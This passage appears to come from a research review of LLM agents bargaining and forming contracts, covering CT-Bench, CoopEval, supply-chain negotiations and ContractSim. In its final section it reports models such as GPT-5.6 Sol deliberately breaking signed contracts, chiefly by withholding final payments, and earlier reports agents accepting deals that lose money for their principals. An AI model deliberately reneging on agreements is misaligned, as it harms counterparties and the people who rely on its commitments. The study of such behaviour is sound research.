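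Wyse and colleagues suggest that models fail to think through the contract and the new route together, and settle for balanced terms. This seems plausible, especially since the prompt gives Red a finished route that works without a deal. Listing a second route that uses Blue's chips would be a simple test. But the explanation doesn't cover Prog-Points, under which Red can profit without changing its route.

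Points contracts were often one-sided. On 39% of Asymmetric boards, only one player would receive points from the other, and the figure was 74% for the two Qwen models. Such a contract can still benefit both players. For example, when two copies of GPT-4.1 negotiated on board 53, Blue needed one red chip. The table assumes that Red hands it over for free and that both players take six-step routes.

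| Points that Blue pays Red | Red's score | Blue's score | Red's gain | Blue's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 70 | 0 | – | – |
| 5 (Blue's first offer) | 70 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 15 (Blue's second offer) | 80 | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| 18 (the signed contract) | 83 | 57 | 13 | 57 |
| 20 (Red's opening demand) | 85 | 55 | 15 | 55 |

Blue's first offer would have given both players the same score, but the whole gain would have gone to Blue, so Red was right to turn it down. Blue then asked for 15 points and said in the same message that it would accept 18, so Red had no reason to go lower.

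Blue receives more than four-fifths of the gain under this seemingly harsh contract, although Wyse and colleagues present the result as a success for Red's aggressive approach. The rules limit payments to 20 points, so a contract alone could not have given Red more than 15 of the 70 points available.

The Nash bargaining solution, a common standard for fair division, splits the gain equally in simple cases like this one. Red would get 105 points and Blue 35. The points contract alone can't produce this split, but regular trading can if Blue trades eight blue chips for the red one. So when Red can finish alone, it can gain more from that advantage through trading than through a points contract.

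### Opening offers and tactics

Red always opens the contract negotiation, which seems to help it when the players bargain over points. It received about 60% of the negotiated points even on boards where both players were in the same position. With Prog-Trading, the players split the squares almost equally on every type of board.

The advantage of going first can be much larger when agents can exchange only a few messages. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, bargained over the price of a single item. With a limit of two messages, one agent makes an offer and the other can only accept or reject it. When both agents knew what the item was worth to each of them, GPT-5.1 sellers received 97.3% of the gain if they made the offer and 0.4% if they responded to one. With a limit of six messages, the figures were 74.5%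 and 32.6%.

Some of this advantage may come from making the last offer. In this design, the agent that speaks first also makes the last offer, because the final message can only accept or reject. GPT-5.1 agents that knew both values continued bargaining until the last offer in 56.7% of negotiations. In about three-quarters of those cases, they used it to demand a larger share than before.

An ultimatum, or final offer, is one of ten tactics that Wyse and colleagues looked for in CT-Bench's negotiations. On Asymmetric boards, Red players who issued ultimatums in Prog-Points negotiations secured an average of 7.4 net points (points they would receive minus points they would give up). This average doesn't isolate the effect of ultimatums, because results can also depend on which model is playing. GPT-4.1, for example, averaged 12.9 net points as Red on Asymmetric boards whatever tactics it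 used. Measuring the effect would require comparing the same model with and without ultimatums.

Pointing to the deadline was associated with a net gain of 1.3 points on Mutually Dependent boards but usually with a net loss on Asymmetric ones. Haiku 4.5 appealed to fairness in 74% of its contract negotiations, compared with 39% for the other models. It also made concessions that lost it points. In one game on an Asymmetric board, it started by demanding 18 points and gradually conceded until the two sides owed each other 10 and 13, a difference of 3 points, which is less than the value of a single chip.

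Evidence conflicts on whether principals can improve their results by telling agents how to bargain. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a competition in which participants wrote and refined prompts for agents that then held about 120,000 negotiations. Warmth, dominance and planning all affected how well the agents did.

In Anthropic's Project Deal, by contrast, asking for an aggressive style made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of it came from the higher asking prices they set beforehand. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. The competitors could revise their prompts after seeing results, while the employees gave their instructions once, in an interview of less than ten minutes. That may be why only the competitors found instructions that worked.

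### What each side knows about the other

In a separate experiment with GPT-4.1, Wyse and colleagues hid each player's chips, position and best route from the other during the contract negotiation. Red's average on Asymmetric boards fell from 12.9 to 5.1 net points. Since one chip is worth 5 points, a Red player who gave Blue a chip under the average hidden-information contract would barely break even. In Prog-Trading negotiations, Red's advantage fell from 0.45 squares to 0.2, a drop that could be due to chance.

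The researchers conclude that Red can charge more when it sees how much Blue depends on it. But the experiment also hid Red's situation from Blue, so Blue no longer knew that Red could finish alone. Blue did know this on board 53, and it conceded the point in its first reply. Hiding the information from one player at a time would show whose knowledge matters more.

Knowing more can even weaken an agent's position. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested five models on the sale of cheap groceries. Each side had a limit, the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would take. Game theory predicts that an agent that knows both limits will capture most of the gain when its opponent knows only its own limit.

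With all five models, the uninformed agent received more of the gain. When only the seller knew both sides' limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyers received 70% of the available gain. When only the buyer knew them, sellers received 68%. In about two-thirds of trials, the uninformed agents opened with offers beyond what the other side could accept, which set a tough starting point. The informed agents made less demanding opening offers and conceded more. Blue may have behaved similarly in CT-Bench, asking for less because it knew how little Red needed a deal.

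In Erdogan and colleagues' price negotiations with four messages, GPT-5.1 agents reached more deals, but far less equal ones, when both sides had full information. They agreed 70% of the time when they knew only whether a profitable price existed, and 93.3% of the time when they knew the exact values. The researchers scored each deal from 0, when one side takes everything, to 1, when the sides share equally. The average fell from 0.84, the score of a 70–30 split, to 0.24, the score of a split of about 94–6.

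Competition over shares can also shrink the total gain. Erdogan and colleagues had pairs of agents exchange two resources, and compared agents that knew only which resource their partner preferred with agents that knew exactly how much their partner valued each one. In markets where the second agent had more scope to increase its own gain at the expense of the total, exact information raised the second GPT-6 Sol agent's gain by 11.1% of the maximum total and lowered the first agent's by 22.5%. With Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3, both agents gained from knowing more.

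### Dividing profits in a supply chain

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* examines a business setting in which neither side earns anything without a deal. Its 9,840 negotiations involve nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller makes a product for $30 per unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40.

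The main results come from 2,160 negotiations in which each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of them and achieved 95.4% of the highest possible joint profit. They took 2.98 rounds on average, while ideal bargainers would need 1.25.

To model the effect of delay, the study reduced each side's profit by a fixed percentage per round, from 10% for a patient player to 60% for the least patient. The agents lost another 21% to 34% of the maximum, depending on how patient the two sides were. The study treats these figures as a stress test. Agents exchange offers within seconds, so a few more rounds may matter little in practice unless people have to approve each one.

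Some agents accepted contracts that lost money for their principals, although the prompt told them not to. This happened in none of the negotiations with the most capable model from each provider, 0.6% of those with the middle tier, and 19.2% of those with the weakest tier. The rate for GPT-4o-mini alone was 36.2%. Usually, the buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from sales. Joint profit can be high under such a contract even though one side would have been better off rejecting it. A program that checks each side's expected profit before signing would catch most of these mistakes, and the study recommends one for weaker models.

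Buyers' average share of the profit varied by provider: 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. When Qwen3-Max bargained with itself, the buyer received 91%. Much of that share was due to weak selling, since Qwen3-Max kept 27% when it sold to models from the other two providers, compared with 48% for Gemini-3-Pro and 43% for GPT-5.2 in the same role.

Patience affected the split more than any other factor in the main experiment. Each agent knew how quickly both sides' profits would shrink with delay, and the side that lost more by waiting tended to get less. But the models responded less strongly than theory predicts. Where ideal bargaining would give the buyer 13% of the profit, buyers got 40%, and where it would give them 91%, they got 71%. Going first hardly mattered, as buyers received 54.1% when they made the first offer and 52.8% when the seller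 did.

The tendency towards an even division resembles the equal splits of squares in CT-Bench, but here an even split benefits both sides because neither can earn anything alone.

GPT-5.2 received more of the profit than GPT-5-mini, a weaker model from the same provider. Its share was 65% when it sold to GPT-5-mini and 52% when it bought from it. Project Deal found a similar advantage with real goods. In parallel runs of the market, Anthropic gave some employees an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 and others one based on the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer; the median price in the market was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

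The employees didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

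## Contracts in social dilemmas

Susan and Roberto have nothing to trade. Each can only work or slack, and their joint project is a *social dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by defecting although all would be better off if all cooperated. AI agents have gained far more from contracts in such games than in CT-Bench. But in these experiments, an agent without a contract usually has to choose alone, with no offers or promises. The results therefore show what a contract adds when agents would otherwise choose selfishly and alone, but not whether it would beat trading, because these games have nothing to trade.

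### Four dilemmas and six models

The broadest of these experiments is CoopEval, which Tewolde and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It includes Susan and Roberto's prisoner's dilemma and three other games.

The *public goods game* has the same rules as in Shi and colleagues' experiments, but each of the three players has only one point to keep or contribute. A contributor gets back half of that point, so keeping it always earns a player half a point more. Yet each player ends up with 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.

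In the *traveler's dilemma*, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If they name the same price, each earns that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2. If both name $5, each earns $5, but either could earn $6 by naming $4 instead. Undercutting by a dollar also earns more when both name $4 or $3, so ideal selfish sellers both name $2.

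In the *trust game*, an investor who has already put $1 into a business decides whether to add $4 more. The business quadruples the money, and its owner decides whether to share the proceeds equally. Neither sees the other's choice. If the investor adds the $4 and the owner shares, each gets $10. But the owner can keep all $20, so a selfish investor keeps the $4, and a selfish owner gets only the $4 made from the first $1.

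The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasons before it answers. Every combination of models played each game three times under most conditions, and the experiment recorded more than 50,000 decisions. The prompt instructed each model to maximize its own points and labelled the actions A0, A1 and so on to keep the models from relying on memorized strategies. Gemini still recognized the prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs at least once.

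Without any help, the newer models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, cooperated in about half of its decisions, and it contributed only about 20% of the time in the public goods game. Contracts therefore had much more room to improve cooperation here than in CT-Bench, where several agents had helped their partners without getting anything in return.

### How the agents made a contract

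In CoopEval, every player proposes a contract that sets one whole number for each action, the same for all players. Anyone who takes an action receives that amount from the other players if the number is positive, or pays them that amount if it is negative.

The players then vote, and each may approve as many proposals as it likes. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and a random draw settles ties. The winning contract takes effect only if every player then signs it, and the software makes the payments.

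For example, Susan could propose 0 for working and −2 for slacking. This matches her earlier contract with Roberto when *t* is 2, so working is better for each of them whatever the other does.

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with three other ways to support cooperation. With *repetition*, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and can see the last three rounds. With *reputation*, each player meets new partners and sees how those partners acted before. With *mediation*, players can let a program choose for them, and they know its plan in advance. The plan might be to cooperate if everyone uses the program and to defect otherwise. Players propose these plans and vote on them, as they do with contracts.

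The table gives average scores across the four dilemmas. Players score 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates.

| Addition to the game | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.227 | – |
| Reputation, partners' own games only | 0.321 | – |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
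| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts closed 79% of the gap between the models' unaided score and full cooperation. CT-Bench's contracts look about as good from a similar starting point. In that benchmark, promises combined with Prog-Trading achieved 78% of the possible gain over no dealings at all, but trading alone achieved 62%. A large gain over no dealings is therefore not evidence that contracts do much better than trading.

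Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts worked well because they state how the incentives change. An agent that sees only a partner's record has to interpret it and decide how to respond. That would also explain why the agents did worse when they saw more of the history. But Tewolde warns that CoopEval tested particular versions of each approach, and that the success of contracts and mediation may depend on the proposal and voting procedure.

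### What happens when users switch models

The right-hand column of the table comes from *replicator dynamics*, a calculation that simulates users gradually switching to the models that earn the most. It starts with equal shares of the six models. In each of 1,000 steps, models that earn more than average gain share and the others lose it, but the models themselves don't learn.

Without a mechanism, this process removes GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, and the average falls almost to zero. With contracts, the models that cooperate under a good contract also earn the most, and the average rises to 0.999.

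However, repetition and mediation do almost as well as contracts after selection. Contracts had a large advantage only while weaker models were still common. Two of these models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to use the mediation program even when it would have helped them, but handled contracts better. Agents that are capable enough and meet the same partners repeatedly may not need a contract in games this simple.

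### The games in which contracts helped most

We can calculate a score for each game from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

| Game | No mechanism | Repetition | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

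Nearly all of the contracts' lead over mediation comes from the public goods game, the only one with three players. If a mediation plan requires everyone to take part, a single model that stays out can spoil it for the other two. A contract also needs everyone's signature, but the models signed readily. Once they have signed a good contract, each does best by contributing, even if another player makes a mistake.

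A good contract is also easy to write for this game. A player gains half a point by keeping their point instead of contributing it, so any fine of 1 or more is enough. In 94% of cases, the models' proposals made contributing the best choice whatever the others did.

The figure for the prisoner's dilemma was 81%, and Qwen3-30B accounted for the shortfall. Its contracts made cooperation an equilibrium but no better than defecting. In this game, that happens only when the payments for the two actions differ by exactly 1 point, which cancels the gain from defecting and leaves a selfish player indifferent. A difference of 2 points would have made cooperation the better choice.

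In the traveler's dilemma, a fine of $1 for any price below $5 removes the gain from undercutting a seller who names $5. But a seller who expects the other to name $4 would still rather name $3. A fine of $3 is needed to make naming $5 at least as good as any other price, whatever the other seller names. Claude's proposals usually removed only the gain from undercutting $5, so each seller still had to trust the other to name $5.

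### One good proposal is enough

In these three games, the payments cancel out when everyone cooperates. Each player therefore gets the same score under any contract that leads to full cooperation, and has no selfish reason to insist on their own. The group needs only one good contract, as long as the other players recognize it. Even if half of all proposals were useless, three players proposing independently would produce at least one good contract in seven out of eight games.

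Players unanimously approved at least one proposal in 70% to 90% of these games, and they signed the winning contract even more often. The models mostly explained their decisions in the games by citing their own payoffs and what a rational opponent would do. The contracts thus seem to have worked by changing incentives, as the theory assumes, rather than by making the models kinder.

### Where contracts did worse

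The trust game was an exception to this agreement. Here, contracts scored lower than repetition and mediation, and all players approved the same proposal less often. The owner gains $10 by keeping the proceeds, so a contract has to set a fine of at least $10 to make sharing worthwhile. Claude's proposals made cooperation stable 83% of the time, compared with only 50% to 67% for the other models' proposals.

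The two players may also want different contracts. The table shows the outcome if both are selfish and respond correctly to the terms.

| Fine for holding back or not sharing | Investor's dollars | Owner's dollars | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| $5 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| $11 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

With a fine of $5, the owner still keeps the proceeds and pays the fine. But the investor gets $5 by investing and only $4 by holding back, so the investor invests. A contract like this doesn't make the owner share, but it produces the highest possible total. The investor would prefer the larger fine and the owner the smaller one, which may explain why they agreed less often.

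Joint reward in this game depends only on whether the investor adds the $4. The average scores imply that investors did so in 78% of games with contracts and 89% with repetition. Some players therefore missed the gain, probably because they had no contract or its fine was too small.

Contracts were also less useful in the *stag hunt*, which Tewolde and colleagues added as a check. Two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but a hunter who can't count on the other is safer hunting hares. Neither gains by abandoning a partner who cooperates, so the players need confidence in each other more than fines.

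The best outcome gives each player 5 points. The models averaged 3.67 without help, 4.33 with contracts, 4.79 with repetition and 4.96 with the simpler form of reputation. Reputation helped most here, although it helped least in the dilemmas. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B both averaged only 3.53 with contracts, and Qwen3-30B did no better with them than without. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models to reason about.

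### How one model can score above 1

Gemini averaged 1.138 across the four dilemmas without reasoning and 1.055 with it, where 1 stands for full cooperation. Scores can exceed 1 because they measure one player's points, and a contract can move points from one player to another without changing the highest possible total.

One contract in the paper's sample prompts gives 18 points for one action and takes 3 for the other. Suppose Susan and Roberto signed it with the reward for working. If only Susan worked, Roberto would owe her the 18-point reward and his own 3-point penalty. She would end up with 21 points and he would have −18. Their total would be 3, the same as without a contract.

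Claude seems to have been on the losing side of such payments. Its average score was 0.557 across the four dilemmas, but about 0.85 across the three other than the public goods game. In the public goods game, it averaged only 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed. This result varied so much between the three repetitions that a few extreme contracts could account for it. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. An agent that cooperates and readily signs contracts can thus raise joint reward while its own principal loses, as some Red players did in CT-Bench.

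### Agents that learned by trial and error

Experiments on contracts between AI agents began before LLM agents were common. Haupt and colleagues used *reinforcement learning*, in which programs start without knowledge of a game and learn from experience which actions earn reward. They tested groups of two, four or eight agents in the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and three longer games that simulate traffic, pollution and the use of a shared resource.

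The researchers wrote a separate contract for each game and left one number in each for the agents to choose. In the shared-resource game, Harvest, agents collect apples that grow back faster when other apples are nearby. An agent that picks the last few apples in an area gains now but leaves less for everybody later. The contract makes any agent that picks an apple in a sparse area pay the others, and the agents choose the size of the payment.

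Agents that learn by trial and error can't see the value of a good contract until they have learned to play well under it, and they won't learn that if they keep rejecting it. Haupt and colleagues therefore trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts first, and only then had them learn which contracts to propose and accept.

In most settings, agents with contracts collected more total reward than selfish agents trained without them. But a person had to identify the harmful behaviour in each game and write a suitable rule against it, so the agents only had to find the right price.

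### Contracts in open text

LLM agents can write their own contracts. In *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023) let two agents negotiate contracts in ordinary language in the video game Minecraft. The agents were versions of Voyager, a program that uses an LLM to play the game, and a judge model applied the contracts.

In one scenario, the players mine iron and diamonds, which are worth different amounts to each of them. Only one player's pickaxe can mine diamonds. The published negotiation is between Gizmo, who values 12 pieces of iron at 4 emeralds each, and Glitch, who values 6 diamonds at 5 emeralds each. Gizmo immediately proposed that each mine what they valued more, for a total of 78 emeralds. They spent the rest of the negotiation discussing how many emeralds Gizmo should pay Glitch.

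| Proposal | Payment to Glitch | Gizmo's total | Glitch's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmo's first | 10 | 38 | 40 |
| Glitch's first | 14 | 34 | 44 |
| Gizmo's second | 9 | 39 | 39 |
| Glitch's second (accepted) | 11 | 37 | 41 |

Glitch's arithmetic mistakes changed how the two agents divided the total, but not the total itself. Glitch rejected the first offer because it added the 10 emeralds to its own total but didn't subtract them from Gizmo's, so it calculated that Gizmo would keep 48. It then asked for 14 and wrongly said that this would make them equal. Gizmo noticed the error and offered an exactly equal split. Glitch answered that diamonds took extra effort to mine, and Gizmo gave in.

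Yocum and colleagues report that the contracts in this scenario led to the best joint result, while selfish players without a contract fell short of it. Unlike work or slacking, iron and diamonds are goods that players could in principle trade after mining them. A version with trading would have shown whether the contract was necessary.

In the other scenario, giant mushrooms grow back only if somebody keeps a river free of slime. One contract gave each player a permanent job, and another had them switch jobs regularly. Both led to better results than play without a contract, but switching took time and the permanent jobs worked better. A contract with a single adjustable payment can't describe a division of labour like this, though it might encourage one. The agents could write either plan in open text, but that didn't ensure they chose the better one.

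### GPT-4 fills in a number

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Get It Cooperating*, returned to fixed contracts and gave them to GPT-4 agents. In each round, a randomly chosen agent could propose a contract and set the payment amount.

| Game | Runs | Total without contracts | Total with contracts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 20 | 60 | 200% |
| Public goods | 10 | 60 | 84 | 40% |
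| Harvest | 5 | 10.32 | 13.72 | 33% |

The gain of 200% is doubtful. In the study's sample prompt, two shops sell coconuts and earn $20 each if both charge a low price and $10 each if both charge a high one. If only one charges the high price, it earns $30 and the other earns nothing. The shops can therefore earn at most $40 together, a gain of 100% over the $20 total when both charge the high price. The researchers must have used other payoffs in the actual runs or made a mistake in the table.

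The agents understood the purpose of the contract. In the sample run, GPT-4 proposed a $15 fine for charging the high price and explained that a shop breaking the agreement would then earn $15 instead of $20.

They were less careful in the public goods game, where each player could invest up to $100 and the group shared a return of 120% of the total investment. In a sample response, GPT-4 suggested a $50 fine for anyone who didn't invest the full amount. The average rewards imply that there were five players, so someone who invested $100 would get back only $24 of it, and a selfish agent would rather pay the fine than lose $76. Yet the agents all invested the full amount in 80% of runs, so they may sometimes have followed contracts that their incentives didn't support.

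With five players, the highest possible total is $100, so contracts closed 60% of the gap between $60 and the maximum. In one run, an agent refused to sign or contribute. Others copied it, and the group gave up on contracts.

In Harvest, four agents played for up to 20 rounds. The apples lasted 18 rounds on average with contracts and 13 without. GPT-4 agents sometimes agreed to fines for picking apples in sparse areas, then picked those apples anyway and lost points.

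When only half of the agents could make contracts, the total rose by 15%, and those who could make contracts did better than the rest. The outsiders responded by picking apples more aggressively but still collected less, although in theory outsiders can benefit when others agree to hold back. The experiment had only five runs, so it is weak evidence about larger groups.

### Did more freedom help?

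These studies gave agents very different amounts of freedom. *Use Your Words*, a student project by Schiavone at the University of Toronto, falls between fixed numbers and open text. Its agents filled in a template with sections for required actions, forbidden actions and reward sharing, but nobody enforced the completed contracts.

| Study | What the agents chose | Who applied the contract | Effect on joint reward |
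|---|---|---|---|
| Haupt and colleagues | One number | Program | Higher in most settings |
| Yan and colleagues | One number | Program | 33% higher in Harvest |
| Tewolde and colleagues | One number per action | Program | Score rose from 0.07 to 0.80 |
| Schiavone | Clauses in a template | Nobody | Higher or unchanged |
| Yocum and colleagues | Open text | Judge model | Higher in both scenarios |

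The table can't settle the question because the studies also used different games and models. More freedom should help ideal agents, or at least not harm them, since they can ignore terms they don't need. But real agents also have to find the good contract among more bad ones.

In Harvest, Yan and colleagues let agents make contracts with selected partners instead of the whole group and decide terms such as how many rounds a contract would last. The agents did worse, and they tended to play worse the more terms they had to consider. The researchers concluded that simpler contracts were more effective for the models of the time.

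Schiavone's results suggest that agents with more freedom may also settle for a plan that is good but not the best. In the game Cash Grab, three agents decide in each of ten rounds whether to take money. A single taker gets 3 points, two takers get 2 each, and three takers get nothing. The best plan is for two agents to take the money each round, which earns 40 points in total over the game. The agents always reached an agreement, but they agreed to take the money one at a time. They earned 25 to 30 points, and 30 is the most that plan allows. They still did far better than agents that all took the money at once.

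The problem persists with more capable models. Sajja and Zimmermann found in 2026 that agents free to write supply contracts in ordinary language left out useful provisions for changing circumstances. The agents got less value from their contracts than a simple program that made concessions by a fixed rule.

But a contract format can also be too restrictive. In Wyse and colleagues' CT-Bench, Prog-Trading contracts, which list squares, raised joint reward more than Prog-Points contracts, whose one or two numbers gave players a reason to help but didn't specify how. A single payment is enough when the harmful action is obvious, as in the public goods game, but agents that also have to coordinate who does what need a contract that lets them write that down.

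## Contracts that nobody enforces

Most of the contracts discussed so far were enforced. CT-Bench's software, for example, takes a promised chip from its owner even if the owner no longer wants to give it. Sajja and colleagues built ContractSim to study agents that write a contract in ordinary language and then decide whether to keep it. Such a contract can raise joint welfare only if the agents choose good terms and mostly stick to them. The agents were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, all much more capable than the models in CT-Bench.

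### Eleven weeks of catering

One agent acts for a customer with $200 to spend, and the other for a caterer. The game lasts 11 weeks. The customer pays in each of the six odd-numbered weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and cooks in each of the five even-numbered weeks. The first payment therefore comes before the first meal, and the last payment comes after the last meal.

In every production week, the customer needs at least one pizza, one pasta and one soup. A pizza takes one tomato, one mozzarella and one basil. A pasta takes one mozzarella and one basil, and a soup takes one tomato. In one version of the game, these dishes are worth $12, $6 and $3 to the customer, and the caterer starts with $20. In the other, they are worth $20, $10 and $5, and the caterer starts with $40.

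The two agents have up to 50 rounds to agree on a price for each dish, the quantities for each production week and the amount of each payment. If they fail, the caterer keeps its starting money and the customer buys the minimum elsewhere for exactly what it is worth to them, so neither side gains. Only the customer knows the budget and the value of the dishes, while the caterer alone knows what ingredients cost and how often supply problems occur. After signing, the agents can't talk or renegotiate, and nobody can get a refund.

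Each version comes with no randomness, a little or a lot, which makes six environments. In the most random ones, a mozzarella costs $1 or $3. The caterer may receive only three to six units from an order of six but pays for all six. Up to two leftover units of each ingredient then spoil before the next production week.

These risks can use up nearly all of the gain from a deal. Suppose the customer buys only the minimum, which is worth $21 a week in the low-value version, or $105 over five weeks. Without randomness, the ingredients cost $8 a week, so the joint gain is $65. With a lot of randomness, a caterer with an empty kitchen has to order four of each ingredient to be certain of getting two. If it orders just enough to be certain every week, it spends about $102 on average over the five weeks, even after using its leftovers, and the joint gain falls to about $3. The caterer can save money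 by accepting some risk of a shortage, but it will then sometimes fail to deliver what it promised.

### What counts as keeping the contract

Sajja and colleagues allow for such bad luck in their definition of a contract. They treat it as a constraint on behaviour, *C*, which equals 1 if both sides do everything they owe and 0 otherwise. The agents' plans comply with the contract if they satisfy this constraint with high enough probability:

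P(*C* = 1) ≥ 1 − *ε*

The researchers set *ε*, the tolerated chance of failure, at 0.05, so a plan counts as compliant if it keeps the contract at least 95% of the time.

They then wrote programs for three kinds of player. In the table, E[*u*] is the player's expected payoff, and *D* changes from 0 to 1 once the player sees its partner break the contract.

| Player | What it does | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
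| Complier | Earns as much as it can while keeping the contract, assuming that its partner keeps it too | Maximize E[*u*] subject to P(*C* = 1) ≥ 0.95 |
| Exploiter | Earns as much as it can from a partner that complies | Maximize E[*u*] without the constraint |
| Conditional complier | Complies until its partner breaks the contract, then protects itself | Complier's plan if *D* = 0, best response to an exploiter if *D* = 1 |

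If no plan reaches 95%, the complier picks the most reliable one. The exploiter never pays or never cooks, and the conditional complier does the same once its partner has broken the contract.

The researchers had these programs carry out 180 computer-generated contracts. Each side's average gain is what it ended up with, on average, minus what it would have had without a deal.

| Customer | Caterer | Customer's gain | Caterer's gain | Joint gain |
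|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional complier | Conditional complier | $144 | $49 | $193 |
| Conditional complier | Exploiter | −$56 | $56 | $0 |
| Exploiter | Conditional complier | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A contract that both sides keep is worth $193 more than no deal, but one exploiter can eliminate that entire gain. The second row repeats the house example. A caterer that takes the first payment and never cooks earns $56, compared with $49 for doing the work. One contract, for $180 of meals, has the customer pay $62 before the first delivery and $68 before the second. A customer that expected to meet an exploiter would be better off not signing.

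### Agreeing too easily

Every model negotiated as customer and as caterer with every model, including itself, three times in each environment. Of these 162 negotiations, 159 ended in a contract, about the same rate as in the supply-chain experiment in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*.

A high rate of agreement is not necessarily good, because in about 15% of the signed contracts at least one side could expect to do worse than with no deal. The problem was randomness: many contracts were Pareto optimal or close to it when there was none, and several pairings still came close when there was a little.

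In these four easier environments, all nine pairings of models reached contracts that benefited both sides on average. With a lot of randomness, seven of the nine did so when the dishes were worth more, but only three did when they were worth less. The calculation for the minimum menu suggests that this is because, with so little to gain, a small mistake about the price or the cost of ingredients leaves one side worse off. Agents that accounted for this would have walked away more often.

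Private information caused some of the difficulty in negotiating. Of the 1,403 contracts the agents proposed, 160 would have cost more than the customer's budget, which the caterer didn't know, and customers accepted none of these. Caterers also made more bargaining errors than customers. Depending on the model, 16% to 35% of caterers passed over an offer better for them than the contract they finally got, compared with 2% to 11% of customers.

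A simple program reached better contracts than the models did. Each side starts with a high target for its own payoff and lowers it towards its outside option as time passes. On each turn, it generates 10,000 random variations of the current offer and proposes one that meets its target. The caterer's side also requires at least a 70% chance of being able to afford the ingredients every week. Neither side has access to the other's private information, and neither can read or write text. The program may do better mainly because it calculates the expected cost of every offer, which a language model can easily neglect in conversation.

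The comparison somewhat favors the program, because the researchers ran it with many different outside options and kept its best reliable contracts, while each pairing of models is represented only by the average of its three attempts. Still, the gap is a poor result for models that can discuss anything they like in a game with only three dishes.

### Clauses for bad luck

Open-ended discussion should help most when supplies are uncertain, since the agents can write down what will happen if something goes wrong. ContractSim recognizes four such *contingency clauses*. Suppose the caterer owes two of each dish, the price of a pasta is $5, and the caterer is one pasta short.

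| Clause | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Substitution | Two extra soups make up for the missing pasta |
| Rollover | The caterer owes three pastas next time instead of two |
| Payment deduction | The customer may pay $5 less next time |
| Termination | The customer may stop paying for good |

With the first three clauses, the contract can survive a shortage that the caterer couldn't prevent, which would otherwise be a breach. Sajja and colleagues calculate that contracts with contingency clauses can give both sides more, with the same reliability, in the most random environments.

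But the agents didn't include such clauses unless their prompt suggested it. Even then, the contracts were hardly more reliable. The agents may have chosen the wrong clauses or attached them to quantities that were too ambitious.

A clause can also make a contract worse. When the researchers added payment deductions to 30 of their computer-generated contracts and changed nothing else, nine no longer benefited both sides. A deduction moves the cost of bad luck from the customer to the caterer, who then needs a higher price to come out ahead. The two sides therefore have to negotiate the clause and the price together.

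### Who kept the contract

To test whether the models keep contracts, the researchers had each one play the 180 computer-generated contracts in both roles, with a reference program as its partner. The next table covers the games with a conditional complier, a partner that never cheats first. It shows how often each model broke the contract first, how many of those breaches were deliberate, and how much more or less the model earned than a conditional complier would have in its place.

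| Model | Role | Broke the contract first | Deliberate breaches | Difference in payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Customer | 27% | 90% | +$3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Customer | 44% | 96% | +$12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Customer | 90% | 95% | +$22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Caterer | 42% | 89% | +$5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Caterer | 16% | 28% | −$8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Caterer | 29% | 50% | +$6 |

The conditional complier itself never broke a contract first as a customer, and did so in 2.8% of games as a caterer.

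The caterer delivers the last meals in week 10, but the customer's last payment is due in week 11. By then, the caterer has nothing left to withhold, so the customer loses nothing by keeping the money. The figures fit well with customers cheating mainly on this payment. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90% of games but still made 83% of its payments, or about five out of six. The other two models also missed little more than one payment per game in which they cheated.

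A withheld final payment is the kind of breach that harms joint welfare least, because it moves money from the caterer to the customer after all the food has arrived. Blue's broken promise in CT-Bench likewise moved points without reducing the total. A 90% rate of withheld payments is therefore less harmful to joint welfare than it seems.

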